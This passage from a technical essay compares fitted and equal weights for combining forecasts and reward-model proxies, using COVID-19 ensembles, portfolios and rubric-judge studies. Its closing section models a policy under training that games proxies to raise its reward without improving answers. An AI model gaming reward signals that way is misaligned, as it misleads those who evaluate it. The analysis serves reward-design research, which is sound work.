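The most instructive comparison comes from epidemiology, because fitted weights sometimes did better than unfitted combinations and sometimes did worse. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from teams in universities, government and industry. The Hub combined them, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the combination. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiments behind the Hub's choice of method.

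Each team forecast weekly deaths or cases one to four weeks ahead as a set of quantiles, which are levels that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. The researchers scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is lower when the quantiles are closer to the outcome. They compared each team's score with that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest figure. A relative score below 1 means the team did better.

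The trained methods turned these scores into weights:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta s_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta s_j}}$$

where $s_m$ is the relative score of forecaster $m$ over the previous 12 weeks. Only $\theta$ had to be fitted, and the Hub's researchers updated it every week. At $\theta = 0$ all the weights are equal. At $\theta = 5$, a forecaster with a score of 0.6 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 1. The versions that Ray and colleagues tested in the end used the ten forecasters with the best recent scores and combined them by a weighted mean or a weighted median. The untrained methods were the plain mean and the plain median of all the forecasts.

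Ray and colleagues took two precautions that many comparisons lack. They fitted the weights to the figures available at the time, because later corrections could change which forecasters looked good and give trained weights an advantage they wouldn't have had in practice. They also finalized the methods on May 3, 2021 and scored them on forecasts made through March 14, 2022, so nobody could adjust a method to suit the test.

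| Forecasts | Lower error during development, to April 2021 | Lower error after the methods were fixed |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths | Trained weights | Trained weights |
| US cases | Trained weights | Equal weights |
| European deaths | Not part of development | Equal weights |
| European cases | Not part of development | Equal weights |

For US cases, the trained mean and the trained median looked better than the plain median in development, but their average scores were then worse by about 2,000 and 2,400 weekly cases. A team that had used only the development data would have chosen trained weights for both targets.

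A few forecasters of deaths were consistently good for a long time, and the trained method identified them. It beat the plain median in nearly every week. Ray and colleagues attribute this to the fact that deaths follow cases, so a good model could use reported cases to predict changes in deaths. Cases had no comparable early signal, and the case forecasters with the best recent records were often just extending the latest trend.

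This caused the most damage around the peaks. In July 2021, only one forecaster, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave subsided, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained method gave Karlen-pypm more weight just as its forecasts were going wrong. Something similar happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022, when it predicted the rise and then overshot near the peak.

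Estimation error from sampling noise cannot explain most of this. Each 12-week window contained 42 scored combinations of week and horizon per location, or about 2,100 across the 50 states, and the method used them to fit a single number. Many of those forecasts overlap, so they hold less information than their count suggests, but sampling noise is still an unlikely reason for the method to reverse itself within weeks. The weights described past performance accurately, but past performance was a poor guide to later performance. When Ray and colleagues computed the best weights for each week in hindsight, these were only weakly related from one week to the next.

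In January 2022, the researchers reanalyzed the earlier forecasts with a cap on any single forecaster's weight, which kept the weights closer to equal. For cases, a cap of about 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the scores, mostly near the peaks. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or higher changed little, since the method had rarely given one forecaster that much weight. A cap of 0.1, which forces equal weights on the top ten, did not help with either. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3. The researchers chose it after seeing the outcomes, so these results are weaker evidence than the test of the fixed methods.

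The trained method had a different problem in Europe, where about half the models submitted forecasts for only a few countries. It picked its top ten models across all countries, which left it with very few forecasts in many of them. Ray and colleagues suggest that including every model, or fitting weights separately for groups of countries, might help, but they tested neither.

A single extreme forecast could ruin the plain mean, and teams sometimes submitted one because of a software error or a fault in the data. The plain median was less affected by these outliers and usually scored better, often by a lot. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. Equal weights alone therefore don't make a combination robust. An equal-weight average of several reward models would have the same problem if one of them occasionally produced an absurd score.

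### Conditions under which fitted weights won

Fitted weights had beaten the average long before the pandemic. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five procedures for estimating weights, and two were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and the unweighted average. The other three did not match them, so the choice of procedure mattered as much as the decision to fit weights.

A more recent success is FFORMA, which came second in the M4 forecasting competition. Most forecasters fit weights to the history of the one series they want to predict. FFORMA instead learned a rule from many thousands of series that takes features of a series, such as how strong its trend is, and returns weights for a set of standard forecasting methods. Because the rule is based on what worked for similar series, it can set weights for a new series that has only a short history.

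Fitting nine weights to one series with 50 past errors adds 20% to the error variance, but fitting one common set to a thousand such series would add less than 0.02% if the series were independent. A common set would suit some series badly, so FFORMA lets the weights depend on each series' features. This requires a more flexible rule, which takes more data to fit than nine constants would.

Fitted weights succeeded in FFORMA and in the death forecasts for different reasons. FFORMA had far more data than any single economic series provides. The Hub trained its weights for deaths on a modest window, but the forecasters differed in quality and the good ones stayed good. The weights failed for US case forecasts, which had the same window and method but lacked consistently good forecasters. The European survey has no long record, and as far as anyone can tell, its forecasters don't clearly differ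 in skill.

A team that fits a handful of reward weights to preferences from thousands of prompts has an amount of data closer to FFORMA's than to the central bank's. But its proxies may not be stable, and its weights could then fail as the weights for COVID-19 case forecasts did.

### Equal shares and optimized portfolios

Choosing the least risky portfolio is mathematically the same problem as choosing forecast weights. The investor picks the shares $w$ that minimize $w'Sw$, where $S$ is now the covariance matrix of the returns. Conflitti and colleagues point out that their weights, which cannot be negative, correspond to a portfolio without short sales (bets that a price will fall). They also cite DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), who compared equal shares with optimized portfolios and found something similar to the forecast combination puzzle.

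Most investors want a high return as well as a low risk. They choose the shares that maximize

$$w'm - \frac{a}{2}\,w'Sw$$

where $m$ lists the expected returns and $a$ is the investor's aversion to risk. Nobody knows $m$, so the investor substitutes average past returns. The optimizer then favours whichever assets have the highest estimates, and those are disproportionately the assets whose estimates are too high.

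If ten independent stocks each have a true expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, each stock's average return over 25 years has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The highest of the ten averages will typically be about 14%. An investor who cares only about return would buy that stock expecting 14%, but its true expected return is still 8%. Splitting the money equally among all ten stocks also gives an expected return of 8%, with a standard deviation of 6.3% instead of 20%.

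Portfolio choice is a closer parallel to training on a reward than forecasting is. An investor who maximizes estimated return favors assets whose returns are overestimated, so errors that cancel on average across the ten stocks don't cancel in the one chosen. But the investor chooses from a fixed list, and buying a few shares in a company doesn't change what it earns, whereas a policy under training can produce answers that nobody had listed.

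### The objection that the tests are too weak

Many comparisons find no significant difference, so the natural advice is to use the simpler method. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) object in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the usual tests have low *power* (the probability of detecting a real difference).

The earlier example of reward models A and B, with a correlation of 0.5, shows how low the power can be. Switching from equal to optimal weights lowers the average squared error by only 0.049, but the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.42 across cases, more than eight times the gain. With Gaussian errors, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 200 cases (50 years of quarterly data) for an even chance of detecting the gain, and about 460 cases (115 years) for an 80% chance. These counts are for optimal weights that the team already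 knows, and exclude the cases needed to estimate them.

Frazier and colleagues simulated a series, used the first half to fit two models and the weight between them, and used the second half to test whether the fitted combination beat a fixed one. In one setting, the best weight on the first model was 0.25 and the fixed combination used 0.5. For every sample size below 1,000, the test favoured the fitted weight less than half the time. When equal weights were best, the test almost never rejected them, although a test at the 5% level should do so about 5% of the time. Rejecting equal weights therefore took stronger evidence than the test's stated level implied.

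They trace this to the way forecasters usually build combinations, fitting each model separately and then fitting the weights with the models held fixed. Because the error curve is flat at its lowest point, small mistakes in the estimated weight have almost no effect on the measured accuracy. The test statistic then follows a generalized chi-squared distribution in large samples, but the standard critical values are based on a normal distribution.

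A finding that no scheme significantly beats the average is therefore weaker evidence than it is often taken to be. It often means only that the sample was too small to tell, and in a survey with a few dozen rounds that is nearly guaranteed unless the gain is large. Smith and Wallis had argued that the differences were too small to matter in practice. Frazier and colleagues accept that the tests cannot separate the methods, but add that the weights can be surprisingly far apart before a test detects a difference.

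The objection leaves much of the puzzle unexplained. Low power makes a difference hard to confirm, but it doesn't change the measured error of either the plain average or the fitted weights. It therefore can't explain why the average had the smaller error for US cases and stock-index volatility. It also doesn't imply that fitted weights would usually do better if the tests were stronger. A forecaster choosing a method for next quarter needs the one with the lower expected error, and estimation error raises the expected error of fitted weights whether or not a test can detect it.

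Frazier and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that, except in trivial cases, the puzzle disappears if forecasters fit the models and the weights together in one step. They report that one-step fitting resolves the puzzle in an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index, where two-step combinations of certain volatility models had shown it.

Their simulation makes it possible to see where the benefit comes from. The outcome depends on its last two values:

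$$y_t = \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

One model predicts $\gamma_1 y_{t-1}$ and the other predicts $\gamma_2 y_{t-2}$, so a combination with weight $\eta$ on the first predicts

$$\eta\gamma_1 y_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\gamma_2 y_{t-2}$$

The two-step method chooses each $\gamma$ to make its own model as accurate as possible alone. The one-step method can choose them so that $\eta\gamma_1 = \phi_1$ and $(1-\eta)\gamma_2 = \phi_2$, which reproduces the predictable part of the outcome exactly. Equal weights can do this too, with $\gamma_1 = 2\phi_1$ and $\gamma_2 = 2\phi_2$. For point forecasts in this example, the whole improvement therefore comes from fitting the models jointly rather than from the choice of weight.

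One-step fitting is also often impossible. The European Central Bank cannot adjust how the economists in its survey make their forecasts, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub received finished forecasts from its teams. A developer who trains several reward models could in principle fit them jointly with their weights, but would have to estimate many more parameters from the same preferences.

### Forecasts that don't respond to their weights

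In all these comparisons, the forecasts did not change in response to the weights. The economists in the European survey had sent in their answers before Genre and colleagues computed any weights. When the Hub's trained method gave Karlen-pypm more influence in 2021, the model overshot because it projected that the wave would continue, not because it had been tuned to the weighting formula.

A team could conceivably have changed its model to gain more influence at the Hub, especially after the Hub began using trained weights for its official death forecasts in November 2021. Ray and colleagues would have missed this effect because they scored every method on the same submitted forecasts, so a changed forecast would have entered both the trained and the untrained combinations.

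Once a team has trained policies on two different weightings, it can no longer compare the weightings by applying both to a shared record, as a forecaster would. If it trains one copy of a model with equal weights on the proxies and another with fitted weights, the two copies write different answers after a few hundred updates, and the proxies may be less accurate on one set of answers than on the other. The team has to judge the answers each copy produced instead.

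## Fitted and equal reward weights compared as predictors

As long as no policy trains on the weighted sum, every weighting scores the same existing answers, so a team can compare weightings on held-out judgments much as forecasters do. In such tests from 2026, fitted weights usually predicted better than equal weights, but they did worse when a team fitted them separately for each task from only one or two dozen preference pairs.

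### Fitting weights to choices between answers

A forecaster can regress the outcome on the forecasts, but a reward designer often knows only which of two answers people preferred. If they preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$, the weighted sum gives $a$ a lead of

$$m = \sum_k w_k\,\big(r_k(a) - r_k(b)\big)$$

and the weights are right about this pair if $m$ is positive. Counting the errors gives an optimizer little to work with, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Researchers therefore minimize a *loss*, a penalty that depends on the size of the lead.

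The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, treats each choice as partly random. The probability that people prefer $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The *pairwise hinge loss*, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, involves no probabilities and falls to zero once the lead $m$ reaches 1.

| Lead of the preferred answer | Bradley-Terry loss | Hinge loss | Squared hinge loss |
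|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Under the hinge loss, a pair stops affecting the weights once the preferred response outscores the other by at least the margin, whereas under the Bradley-Terry loss every pair keeps some influence. Squaring the hinge loss penalizes large errors much more heavily, so a few mislabelled pairs can shift the weights a lot.

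All these losses use only the differences between two answers, so a pair gives no information about a criterion's weight if both answers get the same score on it. If answers rarely fail a criterion, only a handful of pairs in a data set of thousands may help to estimate its weight.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

*Interpretable preferences via multi-objective reward modeling and mixture-of-experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that is an early example of weights fitted to preferences. The researchers trained a linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then froze the model and the layer, so that an answer's attribute scores stayed fixed while they fitted the weights.

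Many of the attribute scores rose with the length of the answer. To correct for this, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

The researchers chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference set of answers. A small neural network, the *gating network*, then reads the prompt and outputs a weight $g_k(x)$ for each attribute. The final score is

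$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,\tilde r_k(x,y)$$

The last step of the gating network makes all the weights non-negative and scales them to sum to one. The researchers trained the network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The gating network takes the prompt but not the answer as input, so both answers in a pair get the same weights. It can put more weight on correctness for a prompt about code than for one asking for comfort. The gating network cannot produce negative weights, but the length correction adds one on verbosity. Wherever an attribute score rises with verbosity, $\lambda_k$ is positive, so verbosity enters the total with a minus sign.

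Good performance by the whole system doesn't show how much the weights contributed, since most of that performance may come from the attribute scores. To measure the weights' contribution, researchers have to hold the attribute scores fixed and change only how they combine them.

### Equal weights without equal influence

Such a comparison needs a clear idea of what equal weights do. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, asked a judge model whether an answer satisfied each criterion in a rubric. As the score $D_k$ on criterion $k$ they took the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No". Their data also had labels for whether the answer really satisfied the criterion. The *reward gain* of a criterion is the gap between the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it and its average score for answers that don't:

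$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid \text{satisfied}] - E[D_k \mid \text{not satisfied}]$$

In a plain average of $K$ criteria, satisfying criterion $k$ raises the total by $\Delta_k/K$ on average. Criteria on which the judge is more decisive therefore count for more, even though the weights are equal and the scores are in the same unit. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the mean had about 2.5 times the influence of one a standard deviation below.

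Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, an obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. They measured the share of prompts for which the total put all the candidate answers in the right order. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a public data set with a label for every criterion, this share fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. With Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, on RubricHub-6, which has six answers per prompt, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

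Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain enlarges their noise. Suppose criterion A has a gain of 20, criterion B has a gain of 5, and the judge's scores on both have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. If a team adds up the raw scores, an answer that satisfies only A beats an answer that satisfies neither 99% of the time, and an answer that satisfies only B does so 73% of the time. If the team first divides each criterion's scores by its gain, both figures become 80%. The two criteria then have equal influence, but the average accuracy drops from 86% to 80%.

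Leaving the gains unequal can also cause ranking errors, because the better answer may satisfy more criteria while the worse one satisfies those with the largest gains. The raw scores from Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the better answer and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. The best weights should therefore reduce the differences in gain without removing them completely, and a team could try to learn these weights from data.

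### Learned weights and the judge's errors

Fan and colleagues tried this on PointRubric, learning the weights on the training split and evaluating them on the test split. They compared equal weights with the benchmark's official weights (3 for criteria it labels hard and 1 for those it labels soft) and with weights from a 609-parameter network. The network takes the judge's scores for all the candidate answers to a prompt, along with each criterion's type, and outputs one positive weight per criterion. They trained it with the pairwise hinge loss.

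They repeated the comparison with two judges and five ways of converting the scores before adding them up. The last conversion in the table is their own method, which limits each score to the range between the typical low and typical high scores for that prompt. The figures are the percentage of prompts with every answer in the right order.

| Scores added up | Mistral-7B: equal | Official | Learned | Qwen3.6-27B: equal | Official | Learned |
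|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Probability of yes | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| Wins against the other answers | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Clipped scores | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings, by 1.4 points on average. Most of the gains are small. The percentages imply a test set of about 521 prompts, so in four of the nine settings the gain comes from two or three prompts. The ten settings also aren't independent, because they reuse the same answers and only two judges' scores.

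The largest gain, 5.2 points, came with yes-or-no verdicts. With equal weights, these verdicts often add up to the same total for two answers, and Fan and colleagues count a tie as a failure if one answer should rank higher. Unequal weights break many of these ties, which may account for part of the gain.

This comparison defines the true ranking as the one that the official weights give when applied to the true labels. If the judge made no mistakes, its yes-or-no verdicts with the official weights would put every answer in the right order. Yet the learned weights beat the official weights in nine settings and tied with them in the tenth. The official weights already define each criterion's importance, so the network must have learned to compensate for the judge's errors, for instance by giving less weight to criteria that the judge scores erratically.

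Weighting the criteria by importance alone helped little. Official weights did better than equal weights in four settings, worse in four and the same in two, for an average gain of 0.1 points. So the network mainly estimated how reliable each criterion was as a measure, rather than how much it was worth as a component.

Fan and colleagues warn that learned weights are prone to overfitting. The training split has 417 groups of answers, fewer than the network's 609 parameters. They limited the risk by starting the network at equal weights and using cross-validation to choose the amount of regularization and the number of training steps. Stopping early keeps the weights close to equal, which is a form of shrinkage. For Mistral-7B, clipping the scores and keeping equal weights needed no labels and gained 4.4 points over raw scores, far more than learning weights for the raw scores did. For Qwen3.6-27B,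 the same method lost 0.6 points.

### Learning from human preferences on many tasks

PointRubric fixes the importance of each criterion in advance. When people instead pick the answer they prefer, the weights have to capture importance as well as the judge's reliability, so fitting them can help more. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies this case at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. It collects 69 writing tasks, including product descriptions and replies to customers, and defines 37 criteria, which it calls abilities. Each task uses 15 or 16 of them on average. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 10 on each relevant ability, and the researchers averaged the three scores. People who work in retail compared pairs of answers, and the main tests use the 18,780 pairs on which all of them agreed.

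Liang and colleagues fitted one global set of weights to all the tasks, then a set for each category of task, then a set for each task. At the task level, they minimized

$$\sum_{p} \max(0,\; 1 - w'\Delta_p)^2 + \mu\,\lVert w - w_{\text{category}}\rVert^2 \qquad \text{with every } w_k \ge 0$$

where $\Delta_p$ lists the differences between the preferred and the rejected answer in pair $p$, after rescaling each ability by its typical spread. The first term is the squared hinge loss. The second pulls the task's weights toward those of its category, more strongly when $\mu$ is larger. This is shrinkage, but toward weights from related tasks instead of equal weights.

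They divided each task's queries into five parts, fitted weights on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

| Scoring method | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| One overall score from the judges | 78.5% |
| Equal weights on the abilities | 82.5% |
| One global set of fitted weights | 85.2% |
| Fitted weights for each category | 87.1% |
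| Fitted weights for each task | 89.0% |

Scoring the abilities separately and averaging them gained 4 points over a single overall score. Fitting weights for each task gained another 6.4 points, which cut the share of wrong predictions by more than a third.

Several features of the test could overstate the advantage of fitted weights. Liang and colleagues chose the amount of shrinkage using the same five parts on which they report agreement. This can explain only a little of the gain, because the global weights had no such setting and still beat equal weights by 2.6 points. They also counted ties as errors, which could penalize equal weights more, since a plain average of similar whole-number scores ties more easily than a sum with irregular weights. Averaging three judges makes exact ties rarer, however. Unanimous pairs are also easier to predict than most. On a larger set of 39,321 pairs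 that needed only a majority, agreement was 72.7% with equal weights and 77.3% with task weights. The gain was smaller but still clearly above zero, at 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 5.8).

The gain was even smaller for new tasks. Liang and colleagues left out one task at a time, fitted weights to the others and applied them to the missing task. Equal weights matched 82.6% of preferences, global weights 84.6% and category weights 84.8%. The advantage of global over equal weights is probably real, since its confidence interval is 1.2 to 3.0 points, but it is only about a third of what a task gains from having its own preference data.

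### The cost of too few preferences

Liang and colleagues also discarded most of the training queries to test how the weights performed with less data. The first column below gives the average number of pairs per task left for fitting, and the other columns give agreement in percent.

| Pairs per task | Task weights fitted alone | Task weights shrunk toward shared ones | Global weights | Equal weights |
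|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| 21 | 80.4 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 82.5 |
| 52 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.5 |
| 105 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 82.5 |
| About 218 (all) | 88.6 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 82.5 |

With 11 or 21 pairs, fitting about 15 weights separately for each task did worse than a plain average. The two methods broke even somewhere between 21 and 52 pairs. Estimation error would produce this pattern, which closely resembles the forecast combination puzzle.

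Sharing data across tasks removed the problem. Even at 11 pairs per task, the global fit had about 760 pairs for its 37 weights. Shrinking each task's weights toward shared ones did better than both equal and global weights. The best amount of shrinkage fell as the data grew. With all the data, the best setting the researchers found had no shrinkage of the category weights toward the global ones and very little at the task level.

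The fitting method also mattered. Liang and colleagues used the same ability scores as inputs to methods from earlier work, including linear regression and small neural networks. Most reached between 86.2% and 86.9% at their best, but a decision tree reached only 81.2%, below equal weights. A method that kept only its five most heavily weighted abilities reached 81.0%. The small contributions of many abilities evidently added up here, although dropping proxies helps when they are near-copies of each other.

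The individual weights can be imprecise even when agreement is good. Across the 1,069 combinations of a task and an ability, a median of 65 pairs had answers that differed by more than half a point on that ability. About a tenth of the combinations had two or fewer such pairs. When the researchers resampled the queries for user reviews, the share of the weight on style and language ranged from 0% to 73%. If nearly all existing answers satisfy an ability, an error in its weight hardly affects agreement with existing preferences, so measuring that agreement cannot detect the error.

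As on PointRubric, the fitted weights reflect both how much a criterion matters and how reliably the judges score it. The three judges' scores differed by a mean of 1.8 points on subjective criteria and 1.0 on objective ones. A low weight on empathy could mean that shoppers care little about it or that the judges measure it badly. Liang and colleagues interpret the weights as priorities. For example, they say format matters most in food-delivery recommendations because apps display them in a fixed layout. This is plausible, but the preferences alone aren't enough to confirm it.

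### Importance without preference data

When each prompt has its own rubric, there may be no preference pairs from which to fit the weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, instead ask a language model which criteria matter more. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), uses only the prompt and the rubric, so it has no information about how well a judge measures each criterion.

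The model compares two criteria at a time, in both orders, because its choice can depend on which criterion comes first. If it picks the same criterion both times, ICW records that criterion as $\alpha$ times as important as the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise it records a tie. Suppose a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" has three criteria: the answer is correct, it has a heading and it closes in a friendly way. If the model judges correctness more important than each of the others and finds those two equal, then with $\alpha = 3$ the table of comparisons is

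$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 3 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the *principal eigenvector* of this table, the positive column $w$ for which $Aw$ is a multiple of $w$, scaled to sum to one. Here they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A correct answer with neither a heading nor a friendly closing scores 0.6, and a wrong answer with both scores 0.4. Equal weights would score the wrong answer higher, 0.67 to 0.33, and $\alpha = 2$ would produce a tie.

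Comparisons can contradict each other. If the model rates the first criterion above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, no set of weights can match all three judgments. ICW measures how inconsistent the table is and, if it is too inconsistent, shows the model its earlier answers and reasons and has it repeat every comparison. The number of queries grows quickly with the number of criteria, and a rubric with ten criteria needs 90 in each round.

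Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six benchmarks of preference pairs, with a second model judging whether each answer satisfied each criterion. ICW agreed with the recorded preferences more often than equal weights on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 points (2.6 on average). They gave half credit for ties, so breaking ties at random would not have raised the score on average. When they repeated the test with other judges, ICW did better than equal weights in 29 of 30 combinations of judge and benchmark.

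Asking a model to assign all the weights directly worked much less well, gaining 0.2 points on average and lowering scores on two benchmarks. RRD-WU, which reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are correlated, gained 1.7 points. It ignores how important each criterion is and mostly corrects for double counting, so redundant criteria seem to cause a good part of the harm from equal weights.

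The researchers selected $\alpha$ and the limit on inconsistency separately for each benchmark, which could exaggerate ICW's advantage. But the choice of $\alpha$ doesn't seem critical, because on the four benchmarks where they varied it, every value they tried from 2 upward gave a higher average than RRD-WU.

These gains seem to conflict with PointRubric, where weights that were correct by definition barely helped, but the type of score may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues added up yes-or-no verdicts, and the official weights on PointRubric also helped with such verdicts, by 1.3 and 1.7 points. With continuous scores, multiplying a criterion's score by its importance also multiplies its reward gain and its noise, and the official weights mostly made no difference or did harm.

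### Fitting weights to test results

Some tasks have a more objective target than human preferences, which are unreliable. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) judge a coding agent's unfinished work to predict whether it will fix a software bug. The target is whether the final code passes the tests. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares earlier attempts at the same task, then writes criteria, such as whether the agent found the relevant part of the code, and gives each an initial weight.

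The researchers found that the criteria were usually sensible, but the initial weights often put too much emphasis on secondary behaviour and too little on the main type of failure. For each task, they then searched for the weights that agreed best with the test results. On 3,410 held-out pairs of attempts, the share ranked correctly rose from 66.4% to 72.9%.

This is a large gain over model-assigned weights, not equal ones. Model-assigned weights were barely better than equal weights in Yang and colleagues' tests, so fitted weights might have beaten equal ones by a similarly large margin here, though those tests used different models and criteria.

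The highest possible agreement is also well below 100%, because an unfinished attempt can still succeed or fail. Suppose one attempt has a 70% chance of success and another has 40%. When exactly one succeeds, it will be the first attempt 78% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with only 78% of such results.

The held-out pairs come from the same collection of past attempts that the researchers used to build the rubrics. In later training runs, the rubric scores agreed with the test results on 60.9% of 21,938 pairs. Yao and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the agent's behaviour had changed by then.

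### Whether the forecast combination puzzle appears

The puzzle appears in these tests only when data is scarce. The table compares the amount of data used for fitting with the number of quantities fitted. It shows changes in the share of prompts ranked entirely correctly for Fan and colleagues, and in agreement on pairs for Liang and colleagues.

| Fitted weights | Quantities fitted | Judgments used | Change from equal weights, in points |
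|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, network | 609 | 417 groups of answers | −0.2 to +5.2 |
| Liang and colleagues, global | 37 | About 15,000 pairs | +2.6 |
| Liang and colleagues, per task with shrinkage | About 15 per task | About 218 pairs per task | +6.4 |
| Liang and colleagues, per task alone | About 15 per task | 52 pairs per task | +1.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, per task alone | About 15 per task | 11 pairs per task | −4.1 |

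The global fit had about 400 pairs for each weight, far more data than economic forecasters usually have. Many pairs share a query and each records only a choice, so the count overstates the information they provide, but the difference is still large.

Equal weights are also further from the best weights here than they usually are for professional forecasters, because the abilities are separate components that differ in importance and in how easy they are to judge. Fitting could therefore improve predictions more, so a few dozen pairs per task were enough to justify fitting about 15 weights.

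The tests may also favour fitted weights by leaving out the changes over time that often make forecasters' weights less accurate. Liang and colleagues split their queries at random, so the same tasks appeared in the training and test data. When they tested on tasks absent from the training data, the advantage of fitted weights over equal weights shrank by about two thirds.

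## What changes when the weighted sum is optimized

The tests in the previous section scored existing answers. When a team uses the weighted sum to decide which answers a model gives, the process favours answers that the sum scores too highly. If the team only picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the weights that predict best usually also select best. If it trains a policy on the sum, the policy can learn to raise a proxy without giving better answers, and the best predictive weights may then do worse than equal weights.

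### Choosing the best of n answers

The mildest form of optimization, called *best-of-n*, picks the highest-scoring of n answers without training the model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used it with up to 64 answers per prompt. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before, so it rarely returns answers that the model would almost never give.

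Suppose the true value of the answers follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the proxies' combined error is also Gaussian, independent of the true value, with variance $w'Sw$. The score then has variance $s^2 + w'Sw$, and the highest of n scores is on average $c_n\sqrt{s^2+w'Sw}$, where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Part of that high score is luck. With Gaussian variables, the expected true value of an answer is its score times $s^2/(s^2+w'Sw)$, so the chosen answer has an expected true value of

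$$\frac{c_n\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + w'Sw}}$$

The weights affect this value only through $w'Sw$, the error variance that the optimal predictive weights minimize, so the weights that predict best are also best for selection at any n. The table applies the formula to reward models A and B from the earlier example, with an error correlation of 0.5 and $s^2 = 1$.

| Answers drawn | Weights 0.70 and 0.30 | Equal weights | Perfect score |
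|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.36 | 2.33 | 3.24 |

The optimal weights gain 1.3% over equal weights in every row, so drawing more answers doesn't magnify the difference. Estimation error has the same effect as in forecasting, so the break-even point is still about 20 labelled cases.

The scores don't reliably show which weighting is better. With 100 answers, the winner under equal weights scores 3.48 on average and is worth 1.80, while the winner under the optimal weights scores lower (3.44) but is worth more (1.83).

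The formula relies on the bell-curve assumption. Under stronger selection, rare errors can matter more than the average error that the weights minimize. Suppose reward model B also has a fault that adds 20 points to one answer in 1,000. The fault affects only about two pairs of answers in 1,000, so it would barely change the model's measured agreement with held-out preferences. At a weight of 0.30, it adds 6 points to the total, more than the best of 100 ordinary answers usually scores. A draw of 100 answers contains a faulty one about 10% of the time, which lowers the expected true value from 1.83 to about 1.7. A draw of 10,000 contains about ten faulty answers, and one of them is nearly always selected, so the expected true value falls to about 1.1. With equal weights, the fault adds 10 points, which makes a faulty answer even more likely to be selected.

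### A policy that can game its proxies

Training differs from selection because the policy can change what it does. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this can reverse the ranking of two weightings.

The policy chooses an amount of real work $x$ and, for each proxy $i$, an amount of gaming $g_i$ that raises the proxy without improving the answer. Proxy $i$ reads $x + g_i$. Real work costs the policy $x^2/2$, and gaming proxy $i$ costs it $g_i^2/(2m_i)$, so a larger $m_i$ means that the proxy is easier to game. In training, these costs stand for whatever holds the policy back, such as the penalty that many teams impose for moving away from the starting model. The true value is real work minus half of all gaming:

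$$V = x - 0.5\,(g_1 + g_2)$$

The policy ignores $V$ and maximizes the weighted sum minus its costs:

$$w_1(x+g_1) + w_2(x+g_2) - \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{g_1^2}{2m_1} - \frac{g_2^2}{2m_2}$$

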